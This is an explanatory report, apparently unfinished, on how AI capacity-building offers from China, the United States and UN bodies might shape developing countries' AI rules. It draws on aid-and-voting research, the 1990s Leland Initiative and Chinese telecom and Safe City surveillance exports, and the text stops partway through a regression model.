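# AI Capacity Building for Developing Countries as a Contest over Governance Influence

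## What AI capacity building is and who offers it

AI capacity building is help that enables a country to use, build or regulate artificial intelligence. China, the United States and international organisations such as the United Nations offer it to developing countries, a group that diplomats loosely call the Global South. The help includes free models, part-financed data centres and courses for civil servants. Each supplier also has a view of how governments should control AI, and many observers expect its help to spread that view. The result would be governance influence, meaning a change in a country's laws, standards, safety practices or international positions that would not have happened without the supplier.

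### The parts of an offer

Definitions of AI capacity building vary in breadth. Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, includes training for local researchers, data centres and cloud services that local institutions can use, support for local companies, regulatory institutions and technology transfer. Okolo adds the condition that the transfer should build local ability "rather than creating dependencies". Some of what suppliers sell as capacity building would not meet that condition. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China proposed, sets no such condition. It lists activities such as policy exchanges, technical assistance, joint laboratories and personnel training. This broader definition is more useful for studying influence, because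 a supplier's influence may come from the dependency it creates.

The offers have six main parts:

- Models, meaning trained AI systems. Okolo reports that African researchers increasingly use those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because they cost less than American ones.
- Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services on which AI is trained and run.
- Finance, such as loans, grants and equity. In December 2024 the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government investor, put $90 million into Cassava Technologies, an African company that now builds on hardware from the American chip designer Nvidia.
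- Training for officials, engineers and regulators. Chinese workshops in Shanghai and Beijing have drawn participants from more than 40 countries.
- Technical standards. A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a technology works or how people test it. It stays voluntary until a law or a contract requires it, so a ministry that writes a standard into a tender has made it compulsory for every bidder.
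- Help with regulation, such as advice on national strategies, draft laws and new supervisory bodies.

Suppliers often combine several of these. A full-stack package is an integrated offer of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications.

### The gap behind the demand

The shortage is most extreme in compute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, examined the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, public and private. In 2025 the United States had 75% of their computing power, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. These shares are based on where the machines are located, and a data centre in a developing country may still belong to a foreign firm. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, drew on Oxford research in *The Annual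 AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) to report that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. According to the ITU, only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development, while more than 150 have none.

Model development shows a similar pattern. According to the scientific panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

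AI use is also uneven, though much less so. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the South used AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Microsoft's second-quarter figures, reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *微软报告* (2026), were 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap therefore widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although the share of people using AI grew by about 5% in both groups relative to the first quarter. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, derives these estimates from its own usage data and then adjusts them, as *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains.

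Averages for "the South" also cover very different places. The United Arab Emirates has the world's highest rate of AI use, at about 70%, and Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, count it as a Global South country in *The Differentiated Global South*. They divide AI capacity into infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They warn against treating India or Brazil, which can shape rules, like a small island state that depends on templates from UNESCO or a regional body.

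Closing the gap would take more than machines. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, poor connectivity, missing data and a lack of skills among the obstacles to adoption. The Bank advises countries to adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs, and to leave frontier models, the most capable systems, to others. Regulatory capacity is also limited. The scientific panel repeated a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

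Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, its organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A supplier that opens with an offer of help rather than with safety rules is therefore answering the request governments make.

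### Open-weight and hosted models

A country without large data centres can still use an AI model, either by downloading an open-weight model or by connecting to a hosted one. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that developers adjust during training, and they encode what the model has learned. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify the model. A hosted model stays on the servers of its supplier or a partner. Users send requests and receive answers over a network, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model.

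For a government, the difference is partly about control. The scientific panel noted that with open weights, sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access. That control is limited, because the user can adapt the model but usually lacks the training data needed to reproduce it. Open weights also make safety harder to maintain. The developer cannot see how people use a downloaded model or step in when someone misuses it, and further training can weaken its safeguards. The supplier of a hosted model can monitor use and intervene, although the panel judged even the hosts' present ability to curb misuse insufficient. A ministry that picks a downloadable model for independence therefore also takes on safety work that it may not have the staff to do.

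Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes most countries' choice as one between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. This fairly describes the leading products, but American companies have also released open-weight models, Chinese companies also sell hosted ones, and a government could well run a Chinese model on an American firm's cloud.

### Three groups of suppliers

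China's government combines diplomacy, training and projects. Okolo writes that it has an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for developing countries and a Group of Friends at the UN that meets regularly, and that it has announced AI projects for agriculture in Kenya and Nigeria. It also led the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Companies supply most of the technology. Huawei sells chips and cloud services, while Alibaba and DeepSeek publish open-weight models. It is hard to say how much of this counts as a Chinese state offer, since a researcher in Nairobi who downloads DeepSeek's model because it is cheap does not join a programme or sign an agreement with the Chinese government.

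The American offer relies more on companies. Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and others pay for skills courses, research centres, university partnerships and cloud infrastructure. The US government has closed the US Agency for International Development, which used to run most of its digital aid, and several State Department programmes have stalled. The government now promotes exports, chiefly through the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department scheme for selling full-stack packages abroad. Okolo points out that companies can pull out when profits, strategy or trade policy change, and that selling technology does not by itself train regulators or researchers. Okolo was arguing for a larger American effort in January 2026, before the Commerce Department had chosen any packages.

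The UN, its agencies and the World Bank have few chips or models of their own and mostly contribute advice, training, meetings and money raised from others. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a report on funding AI capacity building. Its aim, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, is a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country. A year later, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on capacity building, and Guterres was about to present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. China is one of the nominating countries, so a Chinese training centre may also be part of a UN network. European governments work alongside these multilateral bodies as donors. The EU's research programme has set aside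 €500.5 million for partnerships between African and European institutions, though only part of that concerns AI.

### A short timeline

The rivalry is recent, and in its first year the two governments supported each other's texts at the UN.

- October 2023: China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution, drafted by the United States, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development.
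- July 2024: The Assembly adopts China's resolution on capacity building. It has more than 140 sponsors and American support, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.
- July 2025: President Donald Trump orders a programme to export American AI packages. Days later China publishes a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes WAICO.
- August 2025: The General Assembly sets up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.
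- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.
- July 2026: The panel publishes its first report, all 193 UN members meet in Geneva for the Global Dialogue, and 29 states sign WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai.
- November 2026: The US Commerce Department selects packages under its export scheme, by then called the American SI Exports Program.

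### The rules at stake

A regulatory model is a recognisable set of rules for AI. Three dominate the discussion.

China regulates AI through binding rules for particular services. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer such services to the Chinese public must keep their output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Another rule, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, addressed to other governments, China calls for respect for national sovereignty, equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and testing graded by risk, but does not ask anyone to copy its content controls. "Chinese influence" could therefore mean either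 the spread of China's domestic controls or support for its diplomatic principles.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Federal agencies apply existing law in their own sectors, some states have passed AI laws, and much of the rest is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Yet the export order of July 2025 includes the aim that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Okolo objects that other countries can hardly adopt governance models that barely exist. Cai and Guan see more substance in these models, arguing that the United States governs in practice through its model developers, cloud companies, chip export controls and safety assessment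 standards. If they are right, American influence would appear in contracts and testing practices, or in a parliament's decision not to pass an AI law, a decision that would be hard to trace to any supplier.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires documentation, risk management and human oversight for high-risk uses such as hiring. Chatbot providers must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect on 2 August. The Act also binds foreign companies that sell into the European market, so it can affect practice abroad without any aid programme, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect.

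UN texts set out principles that all three can sign. In the General Assembly's capacity-building resolution, member states combined the language of rights with the language of development. They wrote that AI systems should operate "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights and international law", and they used the phrase "needs, policies and priorities" four times, always about developing countries. The resolution covers only non-military AI and is worded as a recommendation ("encourages", "calls upon"). States said AI systems should ideally be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but none of the fifteen operative paragraphs includes a request for testing before release or for incident reporting. States did encourage developing countries to use UN and other international help in preparing their national AI strategies, which invites outside advice on policy.

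### What would count as influence

Okolo notes that Nigeria's government has expressed support for Chinese initiatives on AI governance. Chinese help may have changed Nigerian officials' minds, or they may already have favoured sovereignty and state-led development and welcomed a supplier who agreed with them. Cai and Guan lean towards the second explanation, crediting developing countries with "limited but meaningful agency". The scientific panel leaned towards the first, warning that countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

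Offers of AI capacity building may lead the countries that accept them to change their rules, or they may only reach governments that already wanted those changes. A statement of support, a signature in Shanghai or a certificate from a training course is consistent with both possibilities. Telling them apart requires knowing what a government had drafted before the offer arrived and what similar governments did without one.

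## How assistance could change a recipient's rules

Policy diffusion is political scientists' term for the process by which one government's policy choices affect another's. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006) to a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy groups the explanations into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. It contrasts all four with the null hypothesis that each government decides alone in response to its own circumstances. An offer of AI help could work through any of the four. It could also work in two ways that fit the scheme less neatly. A supplier's technology can be expensive to replace, and suppliers want support in international bodies as well as similar laws abroad.

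### Conditionality

Conditionality means making help depend on the recipient meeting stated requirements. A supplier that wants a particular rule writes it into the agreement. The recipient government decides that the help justifies adopting the rule, parliament passes it, and the supplier checks that it has passed before releasing the money. For example, a lender might hold back half of a data-centre loan until the borrower has a data protection law.

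This pathway is most likely to fail after the agreement is signed. Simmons and colleagues point out that monitoring and enforcement cost more when the recipient is more resistant. A government can also pass a law and then leave the regulator without staff. The threat to withhold money is weak if another donor will offer the same help without the condition. Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro found in *Contesting Influence* that the United States commits more aid to countries where China commits more, so a government with an offer from one may well have an offer from the other.

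Simmons and colleagues cite researchers who argue that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) because they want an outsider to impose conditions. A finance minister can then tell opponents of a reform that the lender insists on it. In such cases, the loan helps pass a reform the minister already wanted.

### Switching costs

A supplier may not need to state any condition if leaving is hard enough. Switching costs are the money, time and disruption involved in changing supplier. To switch, a ministry that runs its tax system on one company's cloud would have to move the data, rewrite software, retrain staff and probably run two systems side by side for some months. The ministry signs an attractive first contract, then builds more services on the system, which makes leaving harder. The supplier or its home government can later ask for something that the ministry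 would have refused at the start.

Suppose a rival supplier would save the recipient an amount *s* each year for *T* years, the recipient discounts future money at a rate *r*, and switching costs *C*. The recipient changes supplier only if the present value of the savings exceeds the switching cost:

s/(1 + r) + s/(1 + r)² + … + s/(1 + r)ᵀ > C

Suppose switching to a rival supplier would save a ministry $2 million a year for five years. At a 10% discount rate, those savings are worth about $7.6 million today. If switching costs $9 million, the ministry stays with its current supplier. That supplier could then impose rules that cost the ministry up to about $1.4 million in present value, or roughly $370,000 a year, before leaving becomes worthwhile. Such rules could include a content filter or a requirement to store logs abroad.

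The provider's room to influence the ministry's rules depends heavily on how far ahead the ministry looks. A minister who counts only the next three years values the savings from switching at about 5 million and would accept rules costing 4 million to avoid the move. Over seven years the savings are worth 9.7 million, and the ministry switches. A rival could also get the ministry to switch by paying 2 million of the moving costs. Open-weight models reduce the switching cost too, if the ministry has its own hardware and its applications work with another model.

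This condition sets an upper limit on what a supplier could impose, but a company that hopes to sell to other governments has a reason to impose less. Most of what it could impose would be contract terms and working practices inside one ministry, which may never come before parliament.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state could use this kind of dependence. They argue that global networks for money and information tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require domestic institutions that let the state give orders to the hub. The United States and its allies could use both effects in financial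 messaging. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other states.

TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* extends Farrell and Newman's argument to major cloud providers. The argument fits hosted models well, and Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) describes governments' growing dependence on a small number of firms. It fits open-weight models on a ministry's own machines much less well, and Farrell and Newman themselves exclude ordinary commodities with many sellers and no shared network. Cutting off a country's cloud access would also be a drastic way to obtain a clause in its AI law, and any government that watched it happen would have a reason to switch providers early.

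Some evidence from Chinese projects is consistent with lock-in. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016) cites a finding that 85% of the Chinese firms that worked on foreign government loan projects between 1995 and 2010 later did more work in the same countries. *Charity Begins at Home* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) found that Chinese aid projects lead to a surge of Chinese exports to the recipient. But recipients may return to Chinese firms because they were satisfied with them, and repeat business does not show that a recipient changed its rules.

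### Learning through training

Simmons and colleagues define learning as a change in beliefs, or in one's confidence in them, after exposure to new evidence, theories or behaviour. For a training course to change a country's rules through learning, an official who attends has to come across something new, believe it, return to a job that involves writing rules, and persuade superiors who did not attend. The resulting draft then has to pass the legislature. The return home is probably the weakest step, because a trained official may change jobs or have no say over the law.

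The host of a course also chooses what the participants see. Simmons and colleagues describe "channeled" learning, in which policymakers rely on the cases that reach them through existing contacts instead of surveying the whole record. Even a fuller record may not correct this. In the same symposium, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied cuts in public employment in rich countries during the 1980s and 1990s. They found that governments responded to evidence that cuts had improved economic performance but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth.

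If governments learn from each other's results, a policy should spread faster after it has visibly succeeded somewhere. Governments could check a claim about privatisation against growth and deficits, but AI rules are much newer, and there is no agreed measure of whether a risk-based law or a filing system for algorithms has worked. An official who comes home in favour of the host's system may therefore be closer to copying it than to learning from its results.

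### Imitation

Imitation, which the diffusion literature calls emulation, means adopting a policy because respected or similar countries have it, without good evidence that it would work at home. A type of law comes to look like something a modern state should have. Experts and international organisations promote it, officials borrow its structure or wording, and parliament passes it. A supplier can speed this up by sending advisers or a model text. The supplier may also get credit for copying that would have happened anyway, since anyone can read published laws.

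Failure usually comes in implementation. Simmons and colleagues describe research by David Strang and Patricia Chang on the welfare treaties of the International Labour Organization. Many countries ratified them, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. An AI law with careful risk categories but no inspectors could likewise have little effect.

It is also unclear whom governments imitate. *The Globalization of Liberalization* (Simmons and Elkins, 2004) found that changes in countries' foreign economic policies followed both economic competition and changes made by their sociocultural peers. If AI policy spreads the same way, a government would be more likely to copy a neighbour's law than a distant supplier's. However, the 2006 symposium's study of investment treaties found no evidence that countries emulated others with the same region, language or colonial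 history, so peer effects may depend on the type of policy.

### Competition for investment

Governments also change rules to attract investors. When a company is looking for a data centre site, one country may relax a rule or offer a tax break, and its neighbours may do the same because they fear losing the project. A supplier can therefore affect the rules of several countries while negotiating with only one.

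The investment-treaty study by Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons offers some of the best evidence for this mechanism. Developing countries, which usually signed these treaties with rich countries, were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so. IMF borrowers were also more likely to sign, which may reflect some pressure from the IMF.

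Competition can affect AI law only if investors care about the law and governments know that they do. A data-centre company may care more about electricity prices than about rules on hiring algorithms. Where competition does affect the law, a government may drop a rule or never propose it, which is easy to miss. Competition could occasionally make rules stricter, if a country strengthened data protection to attract customers who need it.

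### Coalition building

A supplier may want a government's support in international bodies more than any change in its domestic law. The supplier offers help, and the recipient votes with it or joins its organisation. If enough governments do the same, the supplier's preferred wording becomes an agreed international text, which ministries may later use when they draft national rules.

*Strategies of a Rising Power* argues that, within regional organisations, China directs economic benefits towards countries in leadership positions, such as the chair, because these countries help set the agenda.

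Recipients also act strategically. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, studied 93 developing countries and found that a country's votes with the United States and the size and make-up of its UN delegation affected its aid commitments from Western donors. A government that wants help from two rivals can also skip a vote. Parks, Tierney and colleagues (2016), in *Reflections on this week's coverage in The Economist*, suggest that this lets it avoid embarrassing either one. Of the steps by which assistance could change a recipient's rules, the last, from international text to domestic practice, fails most often.

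### What studies of aid and UN votes found

Researchers have measured diplomatic alignment far more than the other possible effects of aid, because the UN publishes its votes. Much of this work shows what donors reward, but not whether aid changes how recipients vote.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses the rotation of the Council's ten temporary seats to estimate how membership affects aid. It compares each developing country's aid in years on and off the Council from 1946 to 2001, and finds that American aid rose by 59% on average while a country was a member. The increase was larger in years when votes mattered more, as measured by the number of *New York Times* articles about the Council. Members gained essentially nothing in the quietest years and nearly 170% in the most newsworthy ones. Aid rose in the year a country was elected and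 fell back to about its earlier level after its term ended. A gradual improvement in relations cannot easily explain this pattern, because countries cannot serve two terms in a row or predict a crisis years ahead. The 59% average is statistically rather weak, but the estimate for the newsworthy years is firmer. The study is good evidence that the United States acted as if votes were worth buying, but it measured aid received and does not show that any member changed its vote.

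Dreher and colleagues studied Chinese government finance to 50 African countries between 2000 and 2012. They separated aid on generous terms from more commercial lending and compared each with how often a country had voted with China in the UN General Assembly the year before. A rise of 0.1 in voting similarity, on a 0-to-1 scale, went with 51% more grant money. In an earlier version, Parks and colleagues (the same five researchers) reported that the same rise went with 86% more Chinese aid, a category that also includes cheap loans. Countries that recognised Taiwan throughout the period received nothing. Commercial lending followed trade and oil more closely.

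These results come more from comparing countries with one another than from following each country over time, and they use votes to explain aid, so they are evidence that China favours governments that already agree with it. China is not unusual in this. Parks and colleagues note that since 1985 American law has required the State Department to identify important UN votes and the US aid agency to consider them.

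Studies of the opposite direction, from money to votes, disagree:

- Raess, Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, found that China's commercially oriented aid moved recipients towards its foreign policy positions, but only if they were democracies.
- Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio (2024), in *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment*, concluded that Chinese loans to African governments may have strained relations. *Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment*, an earlier version covering 2000 to 2020, reports a small negative effect of lending on voting with China. Its method relies on countries' existing debt to China to isolate the effect of new loans, and that debt could itself reflect old friendships.
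- Steinwand (2024), in *Shifting political influence?*, followed countries from 1990 to 2020. Those that owed much more to China than to Western lenders moved away from China's positions when they defaulted. Steinwand's explanation is that they then needed debt relief from Western governments and the IMF.

Steinwand also argues that where Chinese and Western finance are about equal, their influences offset each other and the recipient is freer to vote as it likes. If that holds for AI, a country that accepts both a Chinese training programme and an American cloud region might be under less pressure than one that accepts only one of them.

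### Why a vote differs from a law

The amount of aid that wins a vote in the General Assembly is a poor guide to the amount needed to change a law. A vote takes an ambassador a moment, usually produces only a recommendation, and can go the other way next year. Many votes concern matters in which the recipient has little at stake. The supplier sees the result at once and can adjust its aid. A law needs drafting, parliamentary time and a budget, and local companies and citizens have to live with it. The supplier can read the text but will find it much harder to see whether anyone enforces it.

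A government's diplomatic positions and its domestic AI rules can also differ. It could support China on sovereignty at the UN and still base its AI law on the European Union's because its exporters sell there. Public attitudes are separate from both. *Chinese aid and democratic values in Latin America* (Freytag, Kautz and Wolf, 2024) examined surveys from 18 countries and found that Chinese aid did not reduce support for democracy.

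### Prior preference and the tests for influence

Governments choose suppliers that suit them, and suppliers also choose which governments to supply. This selection problem can make assistance appear to have influence when it has none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 20 governments are already planning strict state control of online content. Eight of those 10 accept a Chinese AI package, as do two of the others. The original 10 later pass their laws as planned. Now 80% of recipients have such a law, compared with 20% of non-recipients, although the package changed nothing. Studies of surveillance exports face the same problem.

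In an older example of training, Latin American governments sent economics students to the University of Chicago, and many observers credit Chicago's economists with the free-market reforms that followed. Simmons and colleagues raise the possibility that the governments sent the students because they already wanted such reforms. If so, the training may still have mattered, by giving leaders the experts to carry them out. *Chinese Development Lending & the Amplification Effect* (Caskey, 2022) examines a related hypothesis for Chinese loans, that aid amplifies the political institutions a country already has. A supplier has governance influence if it helps a government go further in its chosen direction than the government could have gone alone.

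Several comparisons could help separate influence from prior preference:

- **Drafts from before and after the offer.** A clause that first appears after negotiations began may have come from the supplier.
- **Similar governments without the offer.** They should match the recipients in politics, income and earlier policies. Many countries are writing AI rules anyway.
- **Governments that applied and narrowly missed out.** They wanted the same help, so they probably had similar preferences.
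- **Changes in supply that have nothing to do with the recipient.** Mueller (2023), in *China's Foreign Aid*, found that labour unrest inside China leads the government to give aid contracts to state-owned firms in the affected areas, and that this shifts aid towards countries connected to those firms. A recipient's plans for AI law did not cause the unrest, so a later change in its law would be better evidence of influence.
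- **The direction of the change.** New rules should move towards the particular supplier's regulatory model, for example by copying distinctive wording. Copied wording shows where a text came from, though the drafters may have picked it freely.
- **What happens when the help stops.** If a ministry drops a practice soon after funding ends, the funding was probably holding it in place. Laws are harder to read this way, because they tend to stay on the books whatever the reason for passing them.

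Researchers would also need to record rival offers. If American aid follows Chinese aid, as Caiazzo and colleagues found, a country that receives more from one supplier often receives more from the other, and a study that counts only one may credit it with the other's effect. The statistical comparisons need data from many countries over several years, which most of the AI programmes are too new to provide. For now, dated drafts and interviews with the officials who wrote them are likely to be more informative.

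## What earlier telecom and surveillance exports changed

Suppliers have been building communication networks in developing countries for decades, so telecom exports have a longer record than AI programmes. In the 1990s the United States offered African governments internet connections in return for changes in telecom policy. From around 2000, Chinese state banks lent money for telephone networks, and later for police camera systems, without asking for reforms of that kind. The American programme is a test of whether attaching conditions to aid changes policy, while the Chinese exports test whether technology can change how a country governs when the supplier has not asked it to change its rules.

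### The Leland Initiative

In June 1996 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) presented the Leland Initiative to telecom ministers from 25 African countries. At the time only a handful of African countries had any internet service, and it was usually slow, expensive email in the capital. USAID's own description of the programme, *Leland Initiative*, gives a budget of $15 million over five years for 20 or more countries, or about $150,000 per country per year according to oAfrica's *The Leland Initiative* (2010).

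USAID first sent specialists to review a country's telecom rules and equipment. The two governments then signed a memorandum and drew up a plan for prices, licences and training. USAID waited until then to supply the gateway, the equipment that links a national network to the global internet. Private companies would lease lines to the gateway and sell internet access to the public.

Under USAID's stock memorandum, in a version from 1999, the recipient government promised that:

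- private internet providers could connect to the gateway on equal terms and at cost-based prices;
- people would have "equal and open access to information on the Internet", consistent with the laws already in force;
- the state telephone company would staff and house the gateway, and would compete fairly with private providers;
- USAID would get a yearly report on subscribers, prices and internet policy.

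USAID could suspend its help if the government broke any of these promises, or if suspension was in the interest of the United States. The government could leave on 30 days' notice. The telephone company normally owned the equipment once it arrived, so USAID had less leverage after the gateway was running. USAID could still demand the equipment back if the company misused it.

The promise on access to information was weak, because a government with a censorship law could comply without repealing it. Eritrea got its gateway through Leland in November 2000 and banned its private newspapers less than a year later.

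Ten countries came forward immediately. The programme's coordinator, Lane Smith, told Congress that by May 2001, 17 countries had made "substantial policy reforms" and more than 100 African firms had started selling internet access (*U.S. Lawmakers Review Internet Access in Africa*, State Department, International Information Programs, 2001). Smith said that the first ten countries, with help from the American company AT&T, worked out how to charge less for a wholesale line and still earn a 25% return. They charged internet providers an average of $2,000 a month, while countries outside the programme charged $10,000 or more for similar service. Malawi first rejected the reforms, then asked for help after seeing its neighbours' results, and eleven firms applied for licences there.

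It is unclear how much of this would have happened without Leland. Smith told Congress that USAID helped only countries that wanted to adopt its policies, and that the first ten wanted to deregulate "almost immediately". Comparing them with countries that stayed out therefore can't separate the programme's effect from that of their existing willingness to reform. The same problem affects a 1999 study by the internet researcher Mike Jensen, cited by oAfrica, in which Leland countries appeared to have more internet providers and accounts. Competition was also spreading without the programme. According to the ITU, more than half of African countries already had competing internet providers in early 1998. Smith also said that more than 30 African governments were setting up telecom regulators in 2001, but Leland had only 21 partner countries.

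Leland probably made reform faster and easier for officials who already favoured it. A finance ministry that wanted lower prices but feared losing telephone revenue could see from AT&T's calculations that it would not have to lose much. That contribution is much smaller than persuading 17 governments to accept competition.

The reforms also left much of the monopoly in place. Randy Bush, an American engineer who helped build early networks in Africa, told the Internet Hall of Fame that Leland forced every connection through monopoly telephone companies and "killed insurgent telecoms", but Smith said that USAID refused to help governments that insisted on state monopolies. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the memorandum opened the retail market but left the gateway with the state company. Smith credited the programme with price cuts worth more than $20 million a year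 to consumers in Kenya, a Leland partner. Yet Telkom Kenya kept its monopoly over the internet gateway until August 2004. *Kenyan Monopoly on Internet Backbone Struck Down* (Geist, 2004) reported that a Kenyan tribunal then struck it down at the request of local internet providers.

### Commitments at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) obtained promises on some of the same points without providing equipment. In February 1997, 69 governments agreed to open parts of their telecom markets, and most also accepted all or part of a "reference paper" of regulatory principles. Governments that accept the full paper must prevent dominant operators from abusing their position, make them connect rivals at cost-oriented prices, publish licensing criteria, and keep the regulator separate from every operator. Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Senegal and South Africa, all Leland partners,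 were among the 69.

These commitments are much harder to abandon than a Leland memorandum. The United States brought a case against Mexico over the price of connecting international calls, and in 2004 a WTO panel found that Mexico had broken its commitments under the reference paper. But each government wrote its own schedule and could postpone the difficult parts. South Africa, for example, gave itself until the end of 2003 to introduce a second fixed-line operator. Unlike USAID, the WTO could also offer a bargain in which other governments opened their markets too.

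### Chinese credit and Chinese equipment

Ethiopia was another Leland partner, but it kept its state telecom monopoly until the 2020s. In 2006 it agreed to have ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, expand its network with about $1.5 billion in Chinese credit. The credit was 100 times Leland's entire budget and did not require Ethiopia to open its market.

Chinese companies were expanding in Africa well before China had the Digital Silk Road, the part of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme that covers internet connections, smart cities and AI. Agbebi, in *China's Digital Silk Road and Africa's Technological Future*, traces the growth of Huawei and ZTE largely to the "go out" policy of 1999, which encouraged Chinese companies to work abroad. Chinese officials began promoting the Digital Silk Road in 2015, according to Jili's *The Spread of Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa*. Agbebi notes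 that people now apply the label to projects in countries outside the programme and that some existing projects received it only recently. A long list of Digital Silk Road projects is therefore poor evidence of what the programme itself added.

In many of the larger deals, a government that wanted a network but lacked cash borrowed from a state lender such as the Export-Import Bank of China, usually on condition that a Chinese contractor did the work. Huawei or ZTE installed the equipment, and the government repaid the loan over many years. The network then needed spare parts, software updates and engineers, so support contracts kept the supplier involved. When the operator later expanded the network, new equipment had to work with the old, which gave the first supplier an advantage. The loan conditions mostly covered the choice of contractor and repayment, and did not require the government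 to pass a new telecom law.

*Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter's research from Stanford University's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL), puts Huawei's share of African telecommunications at about 70%. The Carters' data, from the research group AidData, cover 153 Huawei projects worth more than $1.5 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Indonesia was the largest customer, with about $391 million of contracts, followed by Uzbekistan and Cameroon. Many contracts have confidentiality clauses, so the totals are uncertain.

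### Safe City systems

Huawei also sells police technology under the name "Safe City". A Safe City system combines street-camera video with criminal records and other government databases. Software analyses this data for officers in a command centre and may recognise faces and number plates. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, notes that several companies often supply different layers of one system, and that some cities combine Chinese and Western technology. Other Chinese suppliers include ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and the state-owned defence electronics company CEIEC.

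China and the Philippines agreed on one such deal, the Safe Philippines Project, during President Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018. Huawei and a Chinese construction company were to install 12,000 cameras and a command centre linking the police, fire and prison services. The project was to cost 20.31 billion pesos (close to $400 million), of which China's Export-Import Bank was to lend 19.11 billion, or 94%. It aimed to cut crime by 15% and improve response times by 25%. Philippine legislators objected that Chinese intelligence law could oblige Huawei to hand over data, and the interior secretary answered that Filipinos would manage the data and the project. The government thus made a public commitment on data control, though in response to its own legislature rather than to the supplier.

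Counts of such exports vary widely, partly because definitions differ. Greitens found Chinese police surveillance platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019, most of which adopted them in the last several years of that period. That count included only integrated platforms and left out cities that had merely bought Chinese cameras. Earlier counts by research organisations ranged from 18 to 52 countries. Huawei claimed in 2018 to serve more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions, though Greitens suspects that the company exaggerates for marketing. Jili cites a count of 16 African countries using Chinese surveillance technology.

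### Which governments buy surveillance AI

The most detailed study of the trade is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025). They started with the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then used software to search company websites and news reports for more deals in facial recognition and related technology. People checked each deal the software found. The final dataset has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had 250 export deals, with buyers in 83 of the 100 largest economies, compared with 215 deals and buyers in 57 of those economies for the United States.

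A country might buy Chinese surveillance AI simply because it buys a lot of Chinese technology. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as robotics and genomics. Their basic model is:

trade = β₀ + β₁(China) + β₂(AI) + β₃(China × AI) + controls

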